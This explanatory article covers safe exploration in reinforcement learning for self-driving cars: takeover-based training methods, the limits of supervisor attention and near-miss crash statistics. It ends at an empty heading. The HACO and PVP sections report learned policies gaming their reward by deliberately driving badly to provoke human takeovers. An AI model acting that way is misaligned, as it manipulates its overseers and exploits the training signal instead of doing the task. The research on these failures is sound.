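# Safe exploration and learning from minor failures in real-world autonomous driving

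## What does safe exploration mean for a car that learns?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error while keeping its errors small. Exploration means trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know well. A self-driving car faces this problem in ordinary manoeuvres, such as merging from a slip road into motorway traffic. Suppose the car has so far only pulled into gaps of four seconds or more between vehicles. If it never tries a three-second gap, it gathers no evidence on whether three seconds is enough, and in heavy traffic it may wait at the end of the slip road indefinitely. If it picks gaps at random, it will eventually pull out in front of a truck. The car needs some exploration to improve, but the people in the surrounding vehicles, who never agreed to take part, bear some of the risk.

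### States, actions and rewards

Engineers describe such a car using terms from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The *state* is the information the car has at one moment, such as its speed, how much ramp remains, and the positions and speeds of vehicles in the next lane. The *action* is the command it issues next, such as to accelerate slightly and steer left. After each action, the car receives a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses actions based on the state. The car learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over time.

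When a car merges, accelerating hard on the ramp jolts the passenger but lets the car join at traffic speed a few seconds later. Because an action's benefits can come later, the learner maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

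Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, define these terms for a simulated car. Its state includes 120 distance readings like those from a laser scanner, its own speed and steering angle, and ten points along the route ahead. Its action is two numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering. The reward grows with the distance covered along the route and shrinks when the car points the wrong way or drifts from the centre of its lane. Arriving adds 10 to the reward, and failing to arrive subtracts 5. The reward has no term for crashes. Colliding or leaving the road each adds 2 to a separate *cost*, and the learner has to keep its expected cost under a limit.

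Some arithmetic shows why a designer might want that separation. Suppose instead that one reward covers everything: 10 points for merging promptly, nothing for waiting, and minus 1,000 for a collision. Taking a gap with a 1-in-200 chance of a collision then earns 10 points and loses 5 on average, so a learner that works perfectly will take that gap every time. A larger penalty lowers the risk the learner will accept, but not to zero. A separate cost doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In simulation, on 1,000 new scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data, the five standard algorithms that Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained still crashed, and their average costs were between 1.15 and 2.61 per scene, against 0.16 for the expert reference.

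### Why random trying fails on a road

The simplest way to explore is called ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated return, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. A driving policy can realistically make ten decisions a second, as the small research vehicle in *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) does. At that rate, with ε set to 1%, about 6 of the car's 600 decisions each minute are random. A ten-second merge has a 63% chance of including at least one random command.

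Many of those commands would only make the car twitch, since each lasts a tenth of a second, but some would steer it sharply while it is beside a truck. They would also reveal very little about gaps. To find out whether a three-second gap works, the car has to accelerate and steer towards it for several seconds. That takes thirty or more consistent decisions in a row, which independent random picks almost never produce. A learner could instead commit to one unfamiliar plan for the whole manoeuvre. That would test the gap, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns that such coherent exploration may do more harm than random moves, because the learner pursues a bad plan consistently. The paper also mentions strategies that treat untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. On the ramp, such a strategy would favour the tightest gaps, because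 the car has the least data about them.

Researchers studied safe exploration before they applied it to traffic. An early paper by García and Fernández, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, included automatic car parking and helicopter hovering among its test tasks. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) wrote that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions" and sorted the remedies into those that change what the learner maximises and those that change how it explores. A year later, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems in AI safety. Their example was a cleaning robot that may experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Their remedies included practising in simulation, exploring freely only where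 every mistake is recoverable, and asking a human before a risky move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used predictions to restrict exploration while a vehicle learned to handle intersections.

### Safe while learning, and safe afterwards

A policy can be safe when training ends even if the training was dangerous throughout. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that reinforcement learning has traditionally judged only the final policy. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a real vehicle under a human supervisor. During the first 10,000 steps the vehicle drove almost at random and the human took over frequently. Takeovers jumped again at around 50,000 steps, when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles joined the course. By 80,000 steps the vehicle completed the route alone. Testing only the final policy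 would have shown a success but missed all the earlier takeovers. The first full-size car trained by reinforcement learning also depended on a human ready to take control.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, defines safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) still judged this an open problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. One way to state the goal is to limit the probability of catastrophe at every round of training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how safe each state is. Small probabilities still add up, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, repeated 1,000 times, leads to one failure on average.

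A poor policy can also have a clean training record if a supervisor or protective program catches every error during learning. Wagener and colleagues therefore evaluate the finished policy with its protection switched off. *Beyond Safe Execution* measures whether the policy needs fewer corrections as it learns, then freezes it and tests it on a cornering task not used in training.

### What more data can and cannot settle

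When the car on the ramp evaluates a three-second gap, it faces two kinds of uncertainty. First, it may lack accurate estimates of how quickly it can reach traffic speed on a wet surface, or how often drivers on this motorway make room for a merging car. These are fixed facts, so its estimates will improve with experience. García and Fernández call this *parameter uncertainty*; it is also commonly called *epistemic uncertainty*. The second kind, *inherent uncertainty*, remains however many merges the car completes. Even with perfect estimates of such averages, the car cannot predict whether a particular driver is about to glance at a phone.

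After 20 merges into three-second gaps without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean merges, that upper limit drops to 1%. More merges bring it down toward the true rate, but no further. If one driver in a thousand does something that no merging car could survive, the risk is the same for an experienced policy as for a new one, and only a wider gap or a lower speed can reduce it. A better sensor may make a little of this risk predictable by picking up the first sign that a driver is speeding up.

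A policy's average return does not show the inherent uncertainty in its outcomes. García and Fernández repeat an example in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310 (both plus the same small term). Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy, even though its worst outcome is 44 and the second never falls below 310. Most people would give up one point on average to avoid that risk, but a learner will do so only if its objective includes that preference.

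### States with no way back

Trial and error works in a video game because the game restarts. The standard mathematical guarantees for such learning assume that the learner can try every action in every state again and again. On a road, some states allow no second try, such as a collision that kills someone. A collision can also become unavoidable before the impact. A car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 39 metres to stop. If a stationary truck blocks the road 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car is still undamaged but will crash whatever it does. A learner that is penalised only on contact has to work out from crashes which of its earlier decisions made the collision unavoidable.

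*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes a strict test to Moldovan and Abbeel, in which an action is safe only if the learner can still reach every other state afterwards. For driving, it is enough that some available sequence of actions leads back to safety, even if the car cannot return to the ramp it has just left. A state with such a sequence is called recoverable, and engineers can calculate sets of these states in advance. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a helicopter, which may dive towards the ground as long as it can pull out in time.

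A car can also fail in a range of reversible ways, and much of the hope for learning on the road depends on these failures. The table ranks them by harm.

| Failure | Meaning | On the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | An event that came close to a collision by a stated measure but did not become one | The car behind closes to within 1.5 seconds of contact, then brakes |
| Takeover | A human supervisor takes control from the system; official reports call it a disengagement | The safety driver steers back onto the ramp |
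| Minor collision | A contact at low speed that injures nobody | Two bumpers touch in a queue at the end of the ramp |
| Serious crash | A collision that injures or kills someone, or easily could have | A truck strikes the merging car at speed |

A common measure for a near-miss is *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed. For example, a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres a second give 1.5 seconds. The ranking is based on actual harm, so a lower-ranked event can be more dangerous than a higher-ranked one. A near-miss at motorway speed may have come closer to killing someone than any scrape in a queue. Takeovers fit the ranking least well because they depend on human judgement, and a nervous supervisor may step in when nothing was about to happen. Zoox (2026), which runs a fleet of purpose-built robotaxis, grades severity in its safety assessment as collision,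 injury and fatality, and tracks near-misses separately.

### Learning in the car, or between releases

So far, the car on the ramp has done its own learning. This is called *online learning* because the policy changes while the vehicle is driving or between its runs, as in *From Learning to Mastery*. A company can instead have its cars only collect data. Engineers then retrain the policy on computers elsewhere, test it, and install it on the fleet as a *frozen release*, a version that stays the same until the next release.

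The public robotaxi services use frozen software releases, as far as their own documents show. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy learns by reinforcement in a simulator, where crashes harm no one. In the outer loop, an automated critic flags poor driving in records from the real fleet, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the company releases the improved policy only after its safety process approves it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria. Zoox updates its safety case, the documented argument that its service is safe enough, before every software release that affects safety. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports a numbered version, v14.3, trained with an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. This fits the same pattern, though Tesla does not say there whether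 anything in the car adapts between versions.

A frozen release lets testers examine the same policy that will drive the car. With online learning, the policy that merges this afternoon may differ from the one that passed its test this morning. However, freezing the policy delays fixes. According to the chronology filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Zoox stopped its driverless cars in May 2025 to investigate an incident, found the cause, changed the software and put it through safety clearance. The corrected version reached the fleet on May 21, about two weeks after the review began.

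Some exploration still happens on the road when the policy is frozen. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that driving with nobody at the wheel exposes situations that simulation and supervised driving miss. If so, the first weeks of any new release are a trial with partly unknown results, and the company is exploring rather than the car. Zoox reduces the risk by first driving each candidate version in test vehicles with human drivers on watch. Some errors still get through, and then every car has them at once. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software, on public roads since April 23, 2026, could fail to detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes.

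## Can a car learn from the moments when a human takes over?

The human driver in a test car is there to prevent crashes, but each takeover is also evidence that a person judged the car's driving unacceptable at that moment. Engineers can collect this evidence without writing a formula for good driving. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, were the first to use takeovers to train a full-size car by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks).

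### Fifteen minutes on a private road

The car was a Renault Twizy, an electric two-seater weighing 500 kg, and the course was 250 metres of private road. The policy received the car's speed, its steering angle and the image from one roof camera, and it set a steering angle and a target speed. An episode (one continuous attempt) ended when the safety driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h, a limit that kept the likely harm from any error small. The reward was forward speed, which adds up over time to distance, so the car maximised its return by driving as far as it could before a takeover.

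The closest earlier experiment was in 2007, when Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp taught a real car to follow a GPS path on ground without obstacles. Their reward measured the car's distance from the path at every moment. Kendall and colleagues needed no path or map, but their reward gave much less information about each decision.

The car explored by adding random noise to its own commands. In the simulator settings that the team started from, 40% of the deviation at one step carried over to the next, so a swerve lasted longer than a single decision. The team had to balance learning against the safety driver's comfort, because larger noise takes the car into more situations but is harder for the driver to anticipate.

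They compared a learner that worked from raw camera pixels with one that first compressed each image into a short list of numbers using a network called a variational autoencoder. The baselines were random commands and driving straight ahead at constant speed.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
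| Random commands | – | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learner, raw pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learner, compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no takeover | 0 |

The better learner's 11 training episodes averaged only 18 metres, and it then drove the whole road without help. Its total training distance was shorter than the road, so it must have driven at least 50 metres of that road for the first time in the test. But the evidence is narrow, because the car only had to keep to its lane on one road and the figures are the best result for each version.

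Some takeovers had nothing to do with bad driving. For example, the safety driver sometimes had to end an episode because another driver wanted to use the road. For such cases the team built an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the earlier policy. Without it, the car would have learned to avoid whatever it was doing when the other driver appeared.

Kendall and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to their reward, which is that it gives less feedback as the car improves. Random commands led to 34 takeovers in 250 metres, but a policy that needs one takeover in 1,000 kilometres gives the learner almost no feedback. Takeovers also come after the decisions that caused them, and with the team's discount factor of 0.9, an event ten decisions ahead counts for only 35% of its value. A car that earns reward for distance without takeovers may also learn to avoid difficult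 manoeuvres, such as a right turn in the UK.

With this method, the human also has to drive the car back to a starting position after every episode. *Autonomous Algorithm for Training Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Human Intervention* (Lee, Kwon and Seo, 2024) describes a program, tested in simulation, that ends an episode when the car reaches a situation too unlike those it has practised. A conventional rule-based driving program then takes the car back. At a simulated four-way junction, manual resets fell from 600 to 104, while the trained policy's success rate stayed at 87%.

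### Learning from both drivers' actions

*Learning to Drive in a Day* used only the timing of each takeover. A takeover also records the action the car chose and the action the human took instead in the same state. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) used both actions in a method called HACO. The car learns a *proxy value* Q(s, a), a score for taking action a in state s that stands in for a reward. After each takeover, training raises the score of the human's action relative to the car's.

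HACO also penalises the car for causing a takeover, but only at the first step of the takeover. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the car's action and the human's, where each action is a pair of steering and acceleration commands treated as an arrow. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, with the human in control for about 28% of those steps. It collided about 30 times in training and then reached its destination in 83% of test drives. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a crash penalty in its reward reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and collided about 2,770 times.

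The penalty was essential. When Li, Peng and Zhou removed it, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because this made the human take over and human control scored well. In the test, where nobody could take over, it never reached its destination. When they used a fixed penalty of 1 for every takeover, the car learned to stay where it started. They argue that humans often take over late, when the car may already be correcting its mistake, so a fixed penalty punishes a correct action. The cosine penalty is small in that case because the car's action is similar to the human's.

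Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, fixed the scores instead of only ranking them. Training pulls the human's action towards +1 and the car's overruled action towards −1 by minimising

(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_car) + 1)².

A second rule spreads these values to states in which nobody took over. It pulls the score of each action towards γ max Q(s′, a′), the discounted score of the best action in the state that followed. Suppose the car drifts towards a parked van and the supervisor steers left. Steering left then gets +1 and holding course gets −1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, an action one second earlier that led to a state with a +1 option gets about 0.9. An action that led only to poor options gets less. The car can therefore learn from the long stretches between takeovers, which *Learning to Drive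 in a Day* treated only as distance covered.

Peng and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler method, giving a reward of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the car's, but the policy learned nothing useful. The car never carries out the overruled action, so the learner can't see what would have followed and can't apply the −1. Only the +1 remains, so the car gets the most reward by misbehaving until the human takes control.

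Their method, proxy value propagation (PVP), reached 86% success in MetaDrive after 40,000 steps, compared with 22% without the spreading rule. PVP also partly solves the problem of the fading signal by storing human-controlled steps separately and drawing half of every training batch from them, however rare they have become. Before this change, the car sometimes lost the ability to pull away from a standstill, which the human had demonstrated several times but only briefly. In CARLA, another simulator, success fell from 73% to 33% when the team mixed all the steps together.

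HACO's success rate was 14% in this comparison, down from 83% in its own paper. The human used a keyboard here and a steering wheel in the original, and the team repeated the human-supervised baselines only a few times because people's time was limited. The person, the controls or chance could account for much of the gap, and any small difference between these methods is uncertain for the same reasons.

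### From the simulator to a campus road

The vehicle in *From Learning to Mastery* learned on real roads under a human supervisor, using a version of PVP called H-DSAC. H-DSAC keeps the +1 and −1 labels, but its network estimates the mean and spread of the likely returns for each action instead of a single score. The team first tested it in MetaDrive. In the table, SAC and DSAC are ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms without a human, and IWR imitates the human and gives extra weight to takeovers.

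| Method | Steps under human control | Total training steps | Training collisions | Collisions per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 1.00 | 73% |
| DSAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| Imitation of recorded human driving | 50,000 | – | – | 0.12 | 0% |
| IWR | 37,100 | 50,000 | 49 | 4.00 | 70% |
| PVP | 15,700 | 50,000 | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
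| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 50,000 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |

A supervisor cut training collisions by a factor of more than 200. H-DSAC's lead over PVP in success rate is within the variation between runs, but its advantage in test collisions is clearer. Even so, 32 collisions in 50,000 steps (less than an hour and a half at ten steps a second) would end any trial on a public road. The simulated traffic was also hard for people, who had 23 collisions when they drove the same number of steps themselves.

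The road trial took place on the campus of Tianjin University. The vehicle sensed its surroundings with a laser scanner, a camera and radar. Training had no episodes, so the vehicle carried on after each takeover and nobody had to return it to a starting point. Between 10,000 and 40,000 steps it learned to drive straight, though its speed still wavered. It needed 80,000 steps, or about 2.2 hours of driving, before it could complete the route alone. It then drove a second route that it had not trained on, where it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy intersection. These tests show that the policy could handle such situations, but not how reliably, because the team gives no takeover counts for them.

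Learning only from takeovers gives a policy little incentive to drive better than its supervisor. The C-HAC method, from Li, Wang and colleagues' *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), addresses this with a second stage. Once the car has learned from the human, it copies its policy, and the copy continues learning without supervision, from an ordinary reward. At each step the program estimates the return of both policies' actions and follows the copy only if the confidence that its action is better is at least 85%. Suppose the copy's action has an estimated return of 12 and the human-guided action 10. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 2, the confidence is 76% and the car follows the human-guided policy. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the confidence rises to 92% and the car follows the copy.

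In simulation, success rose from 83% to 91% over another 950,000 steps, during which there were about 140 more collisions. Early in the second stage, performance dropped by 20% before it improved. The drop was 50% when the program didn't account for its uncertainty, and 70% when the copy drove all the time. On a real road, this drop would come just after the supervisor had stopped teaching.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested C-HAC on the same campus routes and again did not report takeover counts. The two Tianjin papers don't independently confirm each other, because they share most of their authors and C-HAC's first stage has the same simulation results as H-DSAC. Road training lasted 100,000 steps in total, so the second stage must have had far less practice on the road than in simulation.

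### What if the supervisor is wrong?

All of these methods treat the supervisor's judgement as correct, or nearly so. But supervisors are cautious, and the car copies their caution. Li, Peng and Zhou found that cars trained with HACO drove slowly and gave way too often at intersections. The supervisors usually got the car out of trouble by braking, so the car learned to brake. Similarly, in a C-HAC test in heavy traffic, the human-guided policy slowed down and waited, while the policy with the second stage found a moment to overtake.

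Drivers often take over for reasons other than danger. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied takeovers in production cars driving under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About 36% concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, 34% concerned lane changes, and only 22% concerned avoiding obstacles. If the learning algorithm gives every takeover the same reward of −1, it penalises a wrong turn as heavily as a near-miss with a street cleaner. Some drivers also took over when the car's plan was reasonable, and penalising those takeovers teaches the car to avoid manoeuvres that would have worked.

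Late takeovers cause a different error. PVP treats every step without a takeover as approved by the human. If a supervisor reacts one second late at 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres and makes ten decisions that PVP counts as approved. The human then corrects with an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, when the better lesson would have been to slow down gently a second earlier.

Ren and colleagues tried to learn from 11,162 takeover recordings what the car should have done before the human stepped in. Their program moves the human's correction earlier in half-second steps and adds variations of the car's own plans. A separate network scores these candidates, and the best one replaces what the car did in the six seconds before the takeover if it scores clearly higher. The scoring matters because an earlier correction can be wrong. On a sharply curved ramp, for example, turning sooner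 may take the car off the road.

The original policy succeeded in 70.87% of test scenes reconstructed from real driving, a policy that directly imitated the recordings in 75.30%, and one that used the improved corrections in 81.60%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the program also drew on the car's alternative plans, but it suggests that direct imitation leaves much of the value of a takeover unused.

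In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe a method in which the car imitates a human action only if it estimates that the action is better than the one it would have chosen. The influence of human actions declines as training goes on. In simulator experiments with 40 people, some without a driving licence, they found that training improved without expert supervisors. The weakness is that the car's estimates are least accurate early in training, when it most needs correcting.

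Asking supervisors to step in less often can worsen performance. When HACO's supervisors took over rarely but for longer each time, its success rate fell from 83% to 40%. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) reports that limiting human control to 1,500 frames lowered performance, possibly below that of the system the method was meant to improve. The paper suggests that the car had too few examples to predict when a human would take over.

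### What if the supervisor stops watching?

Peng and colleagues derived a limit on how often a supervised car does something its supervisor would not want. Per step, the expected rate is at most

κ + εψ,

where κ is the share of steps on which the car acts wrongly and the supervisor fails to step in, ε is the supervisor's own error rate, and ψ is the share of time that the supervisor is in control. As the car improves, ψ shrinks and κ accounts for most of what remains.

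A supervisor's inattention can cancel out a large improvement in the policy. Suppose a new policy makes a bad decision on one step in ten, and an alert supervisor misses 1% of those decisions, so κ is 0.001. If the policy improves to one bad decision in 1,000 steps, but the supervisor stops watching and misses all of them, κ is still 0.001. By this measure, the car is no safer than when it began. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

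The theorem assumes a limit on κ, and Peng and colleagues also assume that the supervisor stays attentive throughout training. Their questionnaire of five people aged 20 to 30 measured how stressful the work felt, not how many errors the supervisors missed. On a scale where 5 means relaxed, PVP scored 4.7 and HACO 2.3. One reason was that HACO picks its actions partly at random, and supervisors found the jittery driving tiring to monitor and correct. PVP therefore leaves the randomness out. When the team put it back, success in CARLA fell from 73% to 20%, even though the supervisors supplied almost twice as many corrective steps. They reported that constant swaying made it hard to react when the car suddenly headed for the roadside, so the randomness that helps a car discover new actions can also hide errors that its supervisor is supposed to catch.

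The simulator studies of HACO and PVP also limited supervisor fatigue by having participants work for about an hour at most and then rest for at least three hours. The Tianjin road training ran for 100,000 steps, which is about 2.8 hours at ten decisions a second. Results from a rested supervisor in an hour-long session may overstate how much protection the same person gives in the third hour, particularly once takeovers have become rare.

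Wu and colleagues call long supervision exhausting and tested a lighter schedule, in which participants supervised only 30 of every 100 episodes and the screens were off for the rest. This is possible in a simulator, where an unsupervised crash hurts nobody, but a safety driver on a road can't skip 70% of the journey. Another option is to automate some of the watching. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for training robots, has a second learning program decide when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, and keeps a human only as a backstop. That reduces the workload, but the human still has to notice the cases that both programs miss, and will have had less practice at stepping in.

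## What can a near-miss or a minor collision teach?

Serious crashes would show a learner where its limits are, but they are too harmful to wait for and too rare to learn much from. Near-misses and minor collisions happen far more often and do little or no harm. They are a good substitute only if they are informative about serious crashes, and researchers disagree about how informative they are.

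### Why crashes are too rare to count

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a single crash of some kind. If the true rate is p per mile, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If a car completes 300 merges without a collision, the statistical rule of three still puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate at about 1% per merge.

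In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety in terms of road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate its rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

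The calculation has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires a test of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million. The full-year figure is the fairer benchmark, because fewer people die per mile in the first half of a typical year. A single death during the test raises the requirement from 272 million to about 430 million miles. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but its software changed over those miles, and a strict tester would restart the count at each release.

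Estimating the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. The injury and crash rates in the table come from Kalra and Paddock, and the near-miss rate is invented for comparison.

| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event to show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Death (2025) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
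| Near-miss (invented rate) | 1,000,000 | 300 |

A team could therefore compare two software versions within days by counting their near-misses. Whether the version with fewer near-misses would also kill fewer people depends partly on how the team measures closeness.

### Measuring how close it was

If a car is 12 metres behind a slower van and closing at 8 metres a second, the time to collision is 12/8, or 1.5 seconds, which is a common threshold for a dangerous encounter. *Required braking* is the steady deceleration that would just prevent contact. It equals the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. Here it is 64/24, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. That is firm but ordinary braking, about a third of the 8 metres per second squared that a car can manage on a good surface.

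The same time to collision, 1.5 seconds, can occur in a much worse situation. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car must brake at 6.7 metres per second squared. If it loses one second before reacting, the first case requires 8 metres per second squared, which is just possible, while the second requires 20, which no ordinary car can achieve. A learner given only time to collision would treat the two events as equally bad.

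*Post-encroachment time* is useful when paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there, such as the 0.8 seconds between a cyclist clearing a car's path and the car reaching the same spot. Time to collision may miss this event, because a car and cyclist that keep their speeds and pass 0.8 seconds apart are never on a collision course.

Time to collision assumes that all road users will keep their current velocity. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that scores based on such assumptions may not track the real collision risk in complex, uncertain traffic. For example, a car two metres behind a truck at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, although it will hit the truck if the truck brakes hard.

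### From near-misses to a crash rate

A count of near-misses does not by itself give the probability of a crash, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes in a review of the field. *Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, offers a way to estimate that probability from near-misses. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from ordinary floods. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first concrete model that applied it to traffic crashes.

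The analyst treats a crash as a near-miss whose time to collision reached zero. In the version called *peaks over threshold*, the analyst keeps every event below some threshold, such as one second, and records how far below it each event fell. Call that distance y. Under fairly general conditions, the share of these events that go further than y follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

share beyond y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

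The scale σ sets how quickly events become rarer as they get closer to contact, and the shape ξ sets how the tail ends. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at σ/|ξ| below the threshold. With a threshold of one second, a crash corresponds to y = 1, so the formula gives the share of near-misses that should end in contact, even if the data contain no crashes.

A hypothetical example shows how delicate this is. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 near-misses under one second per million miles, and the shape parameter ξ is −0.2, so the exponent −1/ξ is 5.

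| Scale σ | Share reaching contact | Predicted crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1 − 0.2/0.25)⁵ = 0.00032 | 3.2 |
| 0.22 | (1 − 0.2/0.22)⁵ = 0.0000062 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the scale by 12% cuts the crash forecast by a factor of about 50, and a 20% reduction brings it to zero because the tail then ends exactly at contact. Two curves this similar could both appear to fit the near-misses well. With only 100 of the events, an analyst would estimate the scale with a standard error of about 0.03, which equals the difference between the first two rows. With all 10,000, the standard error drops to about 0.003, so chance is a minor problem and the larger errors come from the analyst's choices, such as where to put the threshold and which measure of closeness to use.

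### Do the forecasts match real crashes?

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) report the most recent test with crash records in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated five real junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England, for one hour each, and repeated each simulation five times. One set of simulated drivers followed fixed rules with default settings, while the other used a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. They extrapolated crashes per year from the near-misses and compared the results with police records for 2021 to 2023. The table gives the forecasts for three of the junctions and the score for all five.

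| Basis of the forecast | Junction c (actual 0.67 a year) | Junction d (actual 2.67) | Junction e (actual 0.33) | Forecasts within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses of learned drivers, each run fitted separately | 0.24 | 4.25 | 0.49 | 5 of 5 |
| Near-misses of learned drivers, all runs pooled | 0.00 | 2.11 | 0.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Near-misses of rule-based drivers | 0.00 | invalid | invalid | 0 of 5 |
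| Simulated crashes of learned drivers, counted directly | 1,752 | 47,304 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

The top row is encouraging, since nobody had adjusted the model to these junctions. But the test is lenient, because the five junctions together had only 17 recorded crashes in three years, which makes the intervals wide. At junction e, any forecast from 0.01 to 1.86 counts as correct, including the pooled forecast of 0.04, which is an eighth of the recorded rate.

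The first two rows also come from the same simulated traffic. At another of the junctions, pooling the runs changed the forecast from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, when the recorded rate was 1, so this real analysis has the same fragility as the invented example. Part of the gap may arise because averaging five separate forecasts gives most of the weight to whichever run had the longest tail.

In the last row, a model that reproduced human near-misses well did not reproduce human crashes, which matters for anyone who trains cars in simulation. Its drivers never crashed at three of the junctions but crashed 27 times in five simulated hours at junction d. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, which contained few crashes.

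Studies of human driving on real roads support the same conclusion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews work that applied extreme value theory to recordings of everyday driving. The estimated collision probabilities agreed with traffic statistics, and the method needed much less driving than a conventional statistical test. However, the estimates depended heavily on the choice of near-miss measure and on other settings that the theory does not specify.

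Self-driving cars can also supply the raw data. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used Waymo sensor recordings and took the lowest time to collision for each pair of vehicles in conflict. This prevents one long encounter from counting as dozens of near-misses, but leaves fewer events to fit. The study covered six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A follow-up, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), extended the method to whole road corridors and added near-misses between vehicles and infrastructure. These studies estimate the risk of a stretch of road and its traffic. To estimate the risk of one driving policy, a company would have to fit the tail to that policy's own near-misses and refit it after each release.

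### Do small and large accidents share causes?

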